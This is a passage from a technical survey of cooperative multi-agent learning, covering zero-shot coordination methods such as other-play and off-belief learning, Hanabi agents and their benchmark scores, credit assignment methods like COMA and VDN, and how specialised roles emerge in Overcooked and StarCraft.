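If one player repeats and the other switches, an initial match is always followed by a mismatch, and the expected total falls to ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −½. Relabelling the levers cannot prevent this, because a symmetry swaps them for the whole game, so "repeat" is still "repeat" after the swap.

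Treutlein and colleagues ran other-play 320 times, and 51 per cent of the resulting policies used one of the two strategies while 49 per cent used the other. Each policy averaged about ½ with its own partner, but the average cross-play score was −0.03. They suggest that the remaining gap between self-play and cross-play for other-play agents in Hanabi may have the same cause. If so, better optimisation alone would not close the gap.

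To address this, Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking function, which gives each policy a number that does not depend on labels. Each designer trains several policies with other-play and keeps the one with the highest number. To compute a policy's number, they play out many games with it and replace the labels in each record with the order in which they first appear, so "left, left" and "right, right" both become "0, 0". They then feed the records to a neural network with random weights, generated from a seed that all the designers share. The policy's number is the network's average output.

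Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal for the label-free problem, and that no designer gains by being the only one to abandon it. In the experiment, the average cross-play score rose to 0.14 when designers chose between two candidates and to the optimum of 0.50 when they chose among eight.

But the shared seed is an arbitrary convention. Treutlein and colleagues tried 20 seeds, and only four favoured "repeat", the policy most people would probably find more natural. A shared preference for simple policies might be a better tie-breaker. In some games, though, none of the candidates seems sensible. In one of their examples, one player has an extra task at the end, so the rules distinguish the two players. If the players fail to match in the first round, every other-play solution has one of them change levers while the other stays put, though nothing in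 the game suggests who should move. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random, but that policy scores lower on the label-free objective, so no optimal algorithm would return it. For this reason, and because of the arbitrary tie-breaking, they think the label-free problem does not capture what zero-shot coordination is for.

The results also depend on which relabellings count as symmetries. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in their 1988 theory of how to select an equilibrium, also required that the solution not depend on labels. But in a two-round game, their definition allows a separate relabelling in each round, so players cannot even use the rule "repeat what worked". With ten levers instead of two, other-play has a single best answer, because players who have matched cannot agree on which of the nine other levers to switch to. That answer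 averages −0.7 over the two rounds, whereas players who must choose at random both times average −1.6.

*Expected Return Symmetries* argues that ordinary symmetries are too few. Suppose two players earn 1 immediately if both choose A, and earn 1 a step later if both choose B. The total is the same, so self-play may settle on either. Yet swapping A and B is not a symmetry, because the rewards arrive at different times. The paper proposes a wider group, made up of all relabellings that turn every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one. (The exact definition uses policies that occasionally try inferior actions, so that it also constrains what players do after a mistake.)

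If the only permitted relabelling changes nothing, other-play is just self-play. But the group of relabellings can be too wide. If it lets any policy turn into any other, the agent prepares for partners who mostly play badly and ends up with the best reply to a random player.

The symmetries also have to be found. Hu and colleagues supply them by hand, which is easy for Hanabi's colours but may not be for an unfamiliar game. In general, finding them is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. Instead of searching the rules, *Expected Return Symmetries* trains policies by self-play and then looks for relabellings that preserve their scores. The resulting agents coordinated better with strangers than agents that had the true symmetries, which suggests that arbitrary labels are only part of the problem.

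### The Cat and Dog game

Unlike the lever game, the Cat and Dog game gives one player information to share. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and cannot see it. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, and Bob will see the light. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or opt out for 0.5 points. The players share all gains and losses.

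Partners who have trained together should use the light. The codes "on for cat" and "on for dog" both earn 10 points every time. But if Alice follows one code and Bob the other, every guess is wrong and loses the team 10 points. If Bob has never met Alice, he has no reason to favour either code. Guessing then has an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, so he should bail out. Alice's options with such a partner are as follows.

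| Alice's choice | Bob's best reply | Team's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Light on or off | bail out | 0.5 |
| End the game | none | 1 |
| Remove the wall | name the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |

Removing the wall, a grounded signal, is therefore the best choice for strangers, although it earns only half of what an established team would get.

Alice should use the light instead only if she is more than 75 per cent confident that Bob will read it as she intends. If Bob always guesses, and reads the light correctly with probability q, it is worth an average of 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, which must exceed the 5 she can get without it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to test language models, which often choose the light without good reason to expect that their partner shares the code.

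### Off-belief learning

Other-play can solve Cat and Dog if someone supplies the symmetries, which are swapping the two animals and swapping "on" with "off". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that needs no symmetries. The method changes how an agent interprets its partner's past actions.

The method starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that chooses every action with equal probability. It then computes a policy π₁, which is the best way to act if everyone has followed π₀ up to now and will follow π₁ from now on. The assumption about the past is deliberately false, since the partner has not been playing at random.

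Suppose agent i has the history τᵢ. This history is compatible with various full histories τ of the game, including the parts that the agent could not see. The agent works out the probability B(τ | τᵢ) of each one, assuming that π₀ produced all the earlier actions. This is the earlier Bayes' rule calculation with π₀ in place of the partner's real policy:

P(h | a) ∝ P(h) · π₀(a | h).

A random player is equally likely to choose the action a whatever private information h it has. The last factor is then the same for every h, so it cancels and leaves P(h | a) = P(h), which means the partner's choice reveals nothing about h. The action's effects can still be informative, because a card that a hint identifies as red must be red, and Bob can see the animal once the wall is gone.

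Next, the agent evaluates each action it could take:

Q(a | τᵢ) = Σ_τ B(τ | τᵢ) [ R(s, a) + Σ_τ′ T(τ′ | τ, a) V(τ′) ].

Here s is the current state in the full history τ, τ′ is a possible continuation, and V(τ′) is the expected later reward if everyone then follows π₁. Finally, the new policy favours actions with higher values:

π₁(a | τᵢ) = exp(Q(a | τᵢ)/κ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(a′ | τᵢ)/κ).

The temperature κ controls how strongly the agent favors better actions. When κ is close to 0, the agent almost always takes the best action, and actions that tie for best are equally likely.

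Cat and Dog shows how these steps work, starting with the last move. If Bob sees only the light, he treats it as if Alice had chosen it at random, so he still considers the two animals equally likely and bails out for 0.5. If the wall is gone, he names the animal and earns 10. Alice expects Bob to act this way, so she removes the wall, which is worth 5 to her, compared with 1 for ending the game and 0.5 for the light. In experiments with ten separately trained agents per method, off-belief agents earned 5 with every partner. Self-play agents earned 10 in about half of the pairings and −10 in the rest.

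The same backward calculation shows why separate runs agree. The value of the last move depends only on the rewards and on B, which π₀ fixes in advance. That determines π₁ at the last move, which determines the values one move earlier, and so on back to the start. Hu and colleagues use this argument to prove that a given π₀ and temperature always lead to the same π₁. Self-play has no such starting point, so it can settle on any self-consistent code.

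An older approach from behavioural economics, the cognitive hierarchy, also starts from a random player, but it assumes that future play is random as well as past play. At its first level, Alice expects Bob to pick one of his three options at random, for an average of (0.5 + 10 − 10)/3, or about 0.17 points. Giving up 5 points to remove the wall would then be a waste, so she ends the game for 1 point. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the higher levels switched from ending the game to using arbitrary light codes, and never tried removing the wall.

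Players who draw no conclusions from each other's choices miss useful information. Off-belief learning can restore such inferences gradually by using π₁ as the starting policy for a second round of training. An agent at the second level assumes its partner has acted like a first-level player. In Hanabi, for example, if the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent may infer that the partner can see why the move would fail. A third level builds on the second in the same way. First-level agents average 20.92 points in Hanabi self-play, and later levels score higher.

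Hu and colleagues prove that each level scores at least as well as the one before, apart from a loss of at most t_max κ/e, where t_max is the maximum number of moves and e is about 2.718. The loss disappears as κ approaches 0. The guarantee also covers play between agents trained separately, because separate runs should produce the same policy at each level. In practice, learning is inexact, and in the Cat and Dog experiments the higher levels began to differ between runs because some situations rarely came up in training and each level magnified the errors of the one below.

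Hanabi has too many possible histories for a program to list them all, so Hu and colleagues first train a network on games played with π₀ to predict a player's hidden cards from what that player has seen. At each turn while π₁ is learning, the program uses this network to draw a plausible hand, then simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply as if that hand were real. The agent learns from the simulated result while the actual game continues. Giving the predictions to an ordinary self-play learner as extra information would not work, because the agents could still invent their own codes.

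The proof of uniqueness requires players to take turns. If both players move once, at the same time, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning becomes self-play. Hu and colleagues solve this by putting the two moves in order and hiding the first until both players have moved, which makes the resulting strategy unique but not necessarily good.

In the lever game, the player who moves second assumes that the first chose one of the ten levers at random. The second player therefore expects 0.1 from a lever that pays 1 and 0.09 from the lever that pays 0.9, and with κ close to 0 chooses at random among the nine levers that pay 1. The first player foresees this and does the same. They average 0.11, and adding more levels does not change this average. Other-play earns 0.9 because it accounts for the partner facing the same problem of choosing between identical levers.

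### Focal points

People often coordinate by using information that these methods leave out. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, two friends who have lost each other in New York must decide separately where to meet. Any place will do if both choose it, but the friends can use the names and reputations of places to pick one that stands out. Schelling called such a choice a focal point.

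Focal points depend on labels that mean something to both people. Hu and colleagues and Treutlein and colleagues deliberately exclude such labels because they want agents to coordinate using only the structure of the game. This can lower the agents' reward. If ten levers all give a reward of 1 and one of them is red, two people could probably coordinate on the red one and earn 1, while players who ignore the colour earn 0.1 on average.

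Labels can also mislead, and Hayler and colleagues give two examples. In the first, one lever has a large red arrow and another pays 1.01, slightly more than the rest. Both are sensible choices, but a player who follows the arrow earns nothing with a partner who follows the payoff. The players also need to agree on which kind of clue takes priority. The second example is from Cat and Dog, where Alice and Bob might let "on" stand for whichever animal comes first in the alphabet. In English that is the cat, but in German it is the dog, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). If one player reads the rules in English and the other in German, they lose 10 points.

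An agent should therefore use a label only if its partner is likely enough to read it the same way. In Cat and Dog, Alice needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. Two people from the same culture may often be that sure, and they would lose points under a method that discards all labels. For agents from unrelated designers, it seems safer to rely on the structure of the game unless there is evidence that they read labels the same way.

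### Conventions formed during play

Strangers can also create a convention during play. In the two-round lever game, players who happen to choose the same lever in the first round can choose it again in the second. An other-play agent can learn to do this, but it may meet a partner who has learned to switch levers instead.

An off-belief agent does not learn to repeat a successful match. When the moves in each round are put in order, the player who moves second assumes that the partner is choosing at random, whatever happened in the first round. The earlier match therefore gives no evidence about the partner's next choice, and both players choose at random again. They average 0 over the two rounds, when repeating the match would have earned them ½. As Hayler and colleagues point out, an agent that interprets the whole history as random play will discard any convention formed during it.

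Hayler and colleagues still prefer this kind of caution to relying on fragile codes, which can fail catastrophically. The payoffs in these small games partly support their view. Ignoring a useful convention loses the team half a point in the lever game, while misreading the light in Cat and Dog leaves it 15 points worse off than removing the wall. But small losses could add up in a long game with many chances to learn about a partner. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt to each other and introduce conventions within a single game, and expect that agents will need fundamentally new methods to do the same.

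## Self-play experiments: how Hanabi teams trained together score so high

Agents trained with other-play or off-belief learning give up some points so that they and unfamiliar partners can understand each other. A team that agrees on a signalling code before the game can keep those points. In 2015, a team of five hand-written Hanabi programs with such a code averaged more than 24 of the 25 points. Learning agents took several more years to reach that level, even in two-player games.

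### Hat-guessing codes

The best hand-written programs use a strategy from a puzzle about hats. Five people each wear a red or a blue hat and can see every hat except their own. One after another, they guess their own colour aloud. If they guess at random, they get 2.5 right on average. They can instead agree that the first person will say "blue" on seeing an odd number of blue hats and "red" otherwise. That guess is right only half the time, but it lets the other four work out their colours. If one of them hears "blue" and sees an even number of blue hats on the other three, their own hat must be blue. With this strategy, the group averages 4.5 correct guesses.

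In *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, Cox, De Silva and colleagues (2015) applied this idea to five-player Hanabi, treating each player's hand as the hat. Their recommendation strategy gives every hand a number from 0 to 7. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" those cards, in the same order. A fixed list of priorities determines the number, so everyone who sees a hand gives it the same number.

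The player giving the hint adds up the numbers assigned to the four teammates' hands, divides by 8 and uses the hint to signal the remainder. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player to the left stands for 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a colour hint to the same players stands for 4, 5, 6 or 7. It does not matter which rank or colour the player names.

Suppose the four hands have the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2. The sum is 6, so the player gives a colour hint to the third player to their left. Each teammate then starts from 6 and subtracts the numbers they can see, adding 8 if the result is negative.

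| Teammate | Numbers they see | Their own number | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on the left | 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 | play the first card |
| Second | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | discard the first card |
| Third | 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 | play the first card |
| Fourth | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | play the third card |

One information token gives four players an instruction each, but these instructions can go out of date. If two players each hold a red 2, the hint may tell both to play it, and the second to do so would lose the team a life. A player told to play a card therefore does so only if nobody has played a card since the hint, or if one teammate has and the team has made fewer than two mistakes. In a million simulated games, the strategy averaged 23.00 points.

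Cox and colleagues' more advanced information strategy uses the numbers to describe cards. For each hand, the players work out from shared knowledge which card is most likely to be playable, and they divide its possible identities into eight groups. For example, a card might have 16 possible identities, three of them useless because the team has already played those cards. Those three share a group, six others get a group each, and the remaining seven share the last. From one hint, the holder learns which group the card belongs to. If the card could still be useful, a second hint about it is enough to identify it. This strategy averaged 24.68 points, with a perfect score in 76 per cent of games.

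Cox and colleagues also simulated players who followed the same rules for choosing moves but cheated by looking at their own cards. The cheats averaged 24.87, only 0.19 points more than the honest team. Cox and colleagues wondered whether any legal strategy could beat the cheats. Jeff Wu's later program, WTFWThat, averaged 24.89 with five players when Bard and colleagues tested it. The cheats' rules for choosing moves were not the best possible, but the comparison shows that agreement in advance can make up for nearly all the hidden information.

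Wu's program, WTFWThat, conveys more information with each hint. As *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) explains, a code that only distinguishes colour hints from rank hints has two signals for each possible recipient, or six in a four-player game. WTFWThat also considers whether the hint points to the recipient's leftmost card. That gives at least three signals per recipient and often four, or 9 to 12 in total, so a player can use one hint to answer more questions about each hand.

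Each player in a two-player game has only one teammate to inform and fewer kinds of hint to choose from. The program WTFWThat averaged 19.45 points in two-player games, well below programs with more humanlike conventions.

### The first learning agents

In 2019, Bard and colleagues compared hand-written programs with two learning agents. The hand-written programs included SmartBot, which tracks what each player knows about each hand, and FireFlower, which uses conventions like those of human players. Of the learning agents, Rainbow trained for 100 million turns, which took about a week on one graphics processor. The Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent, or ACHA, trained for 20 billion turns in a population of at least 30 learners, which took an estimated total of up to 100 years of processor time. The table gives average scores under strict scoring.

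| Program | Type | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | hand-written | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| FireFlower | hand-written | 22.56 | 21.05 | 21.78 | not tested |
| WTFWThat | hand-written, hat code | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| Rainbow | learned | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | learned | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |

Neither learning agent matched the best hand-written program at any team size. Both did much worse with five players than with two, while WTFWThat improved with every added player. With a hat code, a single token informs every teammate, so each hint helps more players as the team grows. Such a code is probably very hard to learn by trial and error, because the sum is of little use until the teammates know how to decode it.

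More training would not necessarily have helped. ACHA's training normally replaces weak learners with copies of strong ones. When Bard and colleagues switched this off, about a third of the two-player runs stalled below 15 points. Agents can also have similar average scores but different aims. FireFlower's creator designed it to get perfect scores, and it did so in 52.6 per cent of two-player games, compared with 15.1 per cent for ACHA, although ACHA's average was slightly higher.

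### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Foerster and colleagues' Bayesian Action Decoder was the first learning agent to outscore the hand-written programs in two-player Hanabi. To infer information from a partner's actions, it must know the partner's policy, which keeps changing during training and includes random exploratory moves.

The method works as if the team had a coach who sees only what all the players see, such as the stacks, the discards and past moves. The coach uses this shared information to maintain a public belief, the probabilities of the hidden cards. Before each turn, the coach issues a partial policy, a list that assigns an action to every hand the partner might hold. The acting player looks at the partner's hand and takes the action listed for it. The coach then rules out every hand to which the list assigns a different action from the one the player took.

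Each player computes the same belief without a separate coach and, because they share a random seed, draws the same list. The players experiment by trying different lists. Even a randomly chosen list works as an exact code when both players have it, so the team can explore new codes while keeping its messages readable.

At the start of a two-player game there are about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, too many to track individually. The program therefore keeps separate probabilities for each card position and estimates each update from a sample of hands, 3,000 in training and 20,000 in the final tests.

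The best agent averaged 24.174 points over 100,000 games under partial scoring. Its strict average was 23.917, and 58.6 per cent of its games were perfect. A similar learner with an ordinary memory network and no Bayesian decoding reached 23.919 under partial scoring, so the decoder added about a quarter of a point to what large-scale training achieved without it. Foerster and colleagues did not test larger Hanabi teams.

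### Conventions a stranger would not guess

The decoder's agents hint "red" or "yellow" to mean "play your newest card", whether or not that card has the named colour. The partner played that card on its next move more than 80 per cent of the time. This is an efficient use of a hint, because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn. All the strongest agents that Foerster and colleagues studied reserved two colours for this message. The agents also sometimes try to play a card that does not fit, giving up a life to tell their partner something.

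David Wu, the creator of FireFlower, studied some of the games and found further conventions. The agents discard their newest card by default, whereas human players typically discard the oldest card they know nothing about. A "green" hint that does not point to the newest card seems to tell the partner to keep the newest card because it is important, probably a 5. The agents give such warnings so reliably that, without one, the partner can infer that the newest card is neither a 5 nor the last copy of a card the team still needs. In one game, a discard implied that a particular card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red, although this information was not immediately useful.

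Once Wu had worked out the conventions, he found most of them sensible, and more efficient in the early game than natural human ones. They are difficult for a newcomer because nothing in the rules links "yellow" to the newest card. Other agents developed different conventions. In Bard and colleagues' experiments, one ACHA agent used colour hints to mean that the partner could probably discard their fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play.

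### The Simplified Action Decoder

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a simpler way to let agents explore without confusing their partners. Many learning agents explore by choosing a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise choosing the action they currently rate highest, called the greedy action. If there are |A| actions, an agent with private information h therefore chooses action a with probability

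P(a | h) = (1 − ε) · 1[π(h) = a] + ε/|A|,

where π(h) is the greedy action. The last term makes every action possible in every situation, so the observer can no longer rule anything out.

Suppose an agent reserves a certain hint for a situation that occurs once in 100 turns. Without exploration, the hint would make the partner certain of that situation. With ε = 0.1 and 20 actions, the agent gives the hint with probability 0.905 in that situation and 0.005 in any other. The partner's confidence should then be

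(0.01 × 0.905) / (0.01 × 0.905 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.65.

Exploration thus does the most damage to messages about rare situations.

Hu and Foerster's solution is to show teammates the greedy action as well as the one the agent actually takes. Only the action taken, which may be random, affects the game, but teammates can base their inferences on the greedy one. They need this extra information only in training, because the agents stop exploring in a real game and the two actions are then always the same. A network with memory learns to make the inferences without calculating explicit probabilities for hidden cards.

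Hu and Foerster trained 13 agents for each method and team size. With two, three, four and five players, the Simplified Action Decoder averaged 23.87, 23.69, 23.27 and 22.06 points. A comparison method without the extra input averaged 23.83, 23.71, 23.03 and 21.18. The extra input therefore made almost no difference in teams of two or three but raised the average by nearly a point in teams of five. Much of the improvement over the agents of early 2019 must have come from better learning techniques in general.

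Training agents to also predict hidden features of the game raised the best two-player score to 24.08 but lowered the scores of larger teams. The best five-player agent averaged 23.01, still almost two points behind WTFWThat. Hu and Foerster suggest their method may fall short because it does not deliberately explore different conventions.

### Search over a shared blueprint

A learned policy has to cover every situation in advance, so it makes some poor choices. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) presents SPARTA, a method that corrects some of these choices during the game. The players first agree on a complete policy called the blueprint, which can be hand-written or learned.

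In the simpler version, only one player, Alice, may depart from the blueprint. She keeps a list of the hands she might hold. Whenever her partner Bob acts, she removes the hands that would have led him to act differently under the blueprint. On her own turn, she draws possible hands from the list and simulates the rest of the game after each legal action, with both players following the blueprint. She departs from the blueprint's move only if another action scores at least 0.05 points more on average. Bob may misread an unusual move, but Alice's simulations include his reaction to it.

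If Bob also searched this way, he would wrongly assume that Alice's past moves came from the blueprint. In the multi-agent version, he therefore reruns her search for every hand he might hold, using the same random seed, and keeps only the hands for which she would have made the move he saw. Alice must later do the same for his search. Facebook AI (2019) explains that this means repeating his calculations about hands that she can see he does not have.

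A player may have nearly 10 million possible hands to check, so the team sets a limit. If the number exceeds the limit, the players postpone the check until later hints have reduced it. Until then, a player without the result follows the blueprint. With a limit of 10,000 hands and SmartBot as the blueprint, players could search on 86 per cent of turns. One game took about 90 hours on a single processor core, compared with two hours when only one player searched.

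Search raised SmartBot's two-player average from 22.99 to 24.21 with one player searching and to 24.46 with both. With search, this hand-written program scored higher than every learning agent without it. When the best Simplified Action Decoder agent was the blueprint, the average rose from 24.08 to 24.53 with one player searching and to 24.61 with both. The share of perfect games rose from 56.1 to 75.5 per cent when both searched.

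Lerer and colleagues also prove that search can lower the expected score by at most

2TΔ|A|/√N,

where T is the maximum number of turns, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulations per decision. For a game of 65 turns with 25 points at stake and 20 actions, the numerator is 65,000. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than one point would then take over four billion simulations per decision, whereas the single-player search used about 150,000 in a whole game. The measured gains are therefore much stronger evidence for the method than the guarantee.

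The comparison with people is less certain. Facebook AI reported that the program exceeded elite human performance, based on the judgement of experienced players who had evaluated it. Lerer and colleagues found no reliable statistics for top players. Experienced players guessed that top players might achieve perfect scores in 60 to 70 per cent of two-player games.

These methods all depend on preparation before the game. SPARTA requires exact knowledge of the partner's policy, hat-guessing players share a numbering system, agents using the Bayesian Action Decoder share a policy and a random seed, and the Simplified Action Decoder trains the team together. Their scores show how well a team can overcome hidden information by prior agreement. They are not evidence about play with strangers, and *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) notes that such agents typically do badly with unfamiliar partners.

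### The best scores now

All the scores above date from before 2025 and are no longer the best for learned agents. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) improved on SPARTA in the two-player game by continuing to train the agent's network during play. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) surveyed results and ranked this method first for two players, with 24.62 points, and WTFWThat with SPARTA first for larger teams.

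The newest record comes from Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their program, Ataraxos, learns by self-play and then trains a second network to predict hidden cards. During a game, it uses those predictions to simulate the results of possible moves, then makes one more learning update for the current decision. The two-player version needed about a hundredth of the computation used by the previous best program.

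| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Foerster's best agents, 2019 | 24.08 | 23.99 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| The same agents with one player searching, 2020 | 24.53 | 24.61 | 24.49 | 23.91 |
| WTFWThat with SPARTA, by 2022 | not listed | 24.83 | **24.96** | **24.94** |
| Ataraxos, 2025 | **24.65** | **24.86** | 24.85 | 24.41 |

Sokota and colleagues describe their results as a new state of the art for every team size. That is true among the learned agents in the table, but the hat code with search averages higher scores for four and five players. Language models score far lower than these specialised programs. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), their self-play scores reach only about the lower quartile of human results.

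Nobody knows the highest possible average, but for four players it can be at most 0.04 points above the current best.

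## Training experiments: how a team with one reward divides the work

Hanabi players take turns and all have the same kinds of move. In many other shared-reward games, players act at the same time and can do different jobs, so a team also has to divide the work. An agent can learn little about how to do this from the score, because every teammate gets the same score no matter how much of the work each one did.

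### Credit for a shared score

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to the team's reward. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe two ways learners get it wrong. An agent may receive a reward for something a teammate did out of its sight and wrongly credit its own last move. Or one agent may learn something useful first, and the other then learns to do nothing because its experiments get in the way. They call this the "lazy agent" problem. In their example, two footballers learn from the number of goals their team scores. Once one becomes the better shot, the other's attempts usually waste a chance, so the weaker player stops shooting.

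This can happen, for example, in a kitchen with two cooks. Cook A either cooks or waits, and cook B either helps or waits. The team's expected scores are as follows.

| | B helps | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooks** | 10 | 8 |
| **A waits** | 3 | 0 |

Early in training, both cooks choose at random and the team averages 5.25. Suppose that in one game A cooks, B waits and the team scores 8. A method that compares this score with the average gives both cooks a signal of 8 − 5.25 = +2.75. This makes B more likely to wait next time, even though B should always help.

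A counterfactual baseline is the average score the team would have got if one cook had chosen again while the other's choice stayed the same. If A still cooks, B's two options average ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9, so B's signal for waiting is 8 − 9 = −1. If B still waits, A's two options average ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4, so A's signal for cooking is 8 − 4 = +4.

This is the method of Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, known as COMA. In general, agent i's signal is

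advantageᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_a′ᵢ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | τᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)),

where Q is the expected total reward, a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, and the sum runs over every action a′ᵢ that agent i could have taken.

Over many games, the simpler method would also teach B to help. When B waits, its signal is +2.75 if A cooks and −5.25 if A does not, averaging −1.25. The counterfactual signals, −1 and −1.5, also average −1.25. Amato explains that the baseline does not bias learning because it does not depend on the agent's own action. The baseline helps by removing noise caused by teammates, which tends to grow with team size.

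An older method, difference rewards, subtracts from the team's reward what the team would have received if the agent had taken a fixed default action. If the default is to wait, B earns 10 − 8 = 2 for helping while A cooks. But someone has to choose the default, and the method usually needs extra simulations. COMA instead trains a network called a critic to estimate Q. The critic takes the full state and everyone's actions as input, but the agents need it only during training. In small StarCraft battles where each agent controlled one unit and saw little of the map, COMA did better than comparable methods, and its best agents were competitive with controllers that had access to the full state.

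The counterfactual baseline holds the teammates' actions fixed, so it does not solve the coordination problems described earlier. In the climbing game, if two players have settled on 7 points, COMA's signal would favor staying there.

Another approach is value decomposition, which *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) places between fully separate learning and learning a single value for the whole team. Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition network, VDN, learns a number for each agent's action and trains the sum of these numbers to predict the team's reward. Each agent can then choose the action for which its own number is highest. In the kitchen example, 7.5 for cooking, 2.5 for helping and a constant of 0.25 reproduce every score to within a quarter of a point. QMIX, the subject of *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement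 Learning* (2020), replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when one agent's number rises. Neither method can represent the game in which players earn 10 for choosing the same letter, because each player's better choice depends on what the partner chooses.

Sunehag and colleagues tested these ideas in mazes where two agents could see only a few squares around them. In Fetch, the team earned 3 points when a player picked up an item and 5 when a player brought it back. VDN learned to attribute these rewards to the right player, although the rewards were not labeled by player. Across seven tasks, VDN did much better than separate learners or a single controller for both agents.

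Even with value decomposition, one agent became lazy when the Fetch maze had a single corridor, unless the two agents shared the same network weights. Sharing weights makes agents behave alike, which is a disadvantage when they need different roles. Sunehag and colleagues therefore also gave each agent an identifying label, and agents with shared weights and labels learned this task perfectly.

### How specialised roles arise

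Roles can come from the task itself. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of task-allocation problems, the curvature of the reward function determines whether a team can gain from its members behaving differently. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. If a task's score is the larger of the two efforts, specialists score 1 on each task, for a total of 2, while agents who divide their effort in the same way total only 1. If a task's score is the sum of the efforts, identical agents also total 2, so specialising brings no benefit.

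In Overcooked, the kitchen can have a similar effect. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, estimate how much faster two cooks would work than one if each made whole soups. Their formula is

S = 1 / Σᵢ (fᵢ / sᵢ),

where fᵢ is the share of time that step i takes. For two cooks, sᵢ is 2 if both can do the step at once and 1 if they cannot. If cooking takes half the time and there is only one pot, S is 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or about 1.33. With a second pot and no other bottleneck, S is 2. The lower S is, the more the cooks should gain by specialising.

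To test this, Mieczkowski and colleagues trained pairs of agents five times on each of 3,200 combinations of kitchen and recipe, and examined the best run for each combination. They compared how often the two agents did each of seven jobs, such as fetching onions or serving soup, and scored the difference from 0 (the same mix of jobs) to 1 (no jobs in common). Pairs scored at least 0.5 in 74.9 per cent of cases. Agents specialised less when kitchens had more pots, and more when kitchens had narrow passages or recipes were longer.

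The formula's predictions had a correlation of −0.49 with specialisation in this experiment and −0.67 in a smaller one where every kitchen was the same size. Efficiency was not the only cause. Agents also tended to specialise in games with more possible states, even when the formula favoured generalists, perhaps because a narrow job is easier to learn. The scale compares the kinds of work agents do, not the amount, so a pair can score 0 even if one cook makes nearly all the soups.

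Chance can decide which agent takes which role. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) trained seven agents to play Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only while the players keep a river clean. The agents used the same small language model and learned from the total number of apples the team ate, but each had its own small set of trainable weights. Three became cleaners, three became eaters and one barely moved, although nobody had assigned roles. The team averaged 93 apples. When all seven agents shared one set of weights, the team averaged 0.1 because they could not learn to clean and eat at the same time.

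Mao and Perrault suggest that random differences at the start of training determine which agent comes to do which job. This is plausible, since the agents began as near copies, but Mao and Perrault examined role assignment in only one run.

Designers can also build roles into the learning method. In *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a role is a list of numbers that the agent samples based on what it currently sees, and a network turns these numbers into a policy. One addition to the training objective makes roles predictable from an agent's past behaviour, so that they do not change at every step. Another encourages any two agents either to have similar roles or to behave differently. In one StarCraft II battle, roles at first corresponded to the units' positions as they formed an arc, and later to their health, with the healthiest units moving forward to draw fire away from injured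 teammates.

*RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) defines a role as a restricted set of actions. The program first learns how each action affects the game and groups actions with similar effects, such as attacks on the same type of enemy. A selector then gives each agent a role for several steps at a time, and the agent can use only the actions in that role. At publication, the method had the best results on 10 of 14 StarCraft II maps, including the nine hardest. The learned policies also transferred to battles with three times as many agents. These tests used policies that had been trained together, so they do not show whether agents from separate training runs would agree on who should do what.

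### Imposed and chosen roles in Overcooked

Two of the original Overcooked kitchens separate the players, but only one forces them to divide the work. In Forced Coordination, one side has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots and the serving area, so the layout determines each player's role. In Asymmetric Advantages, each side has everything a cook needs, so the players can divide the work or leave it all to one of them.

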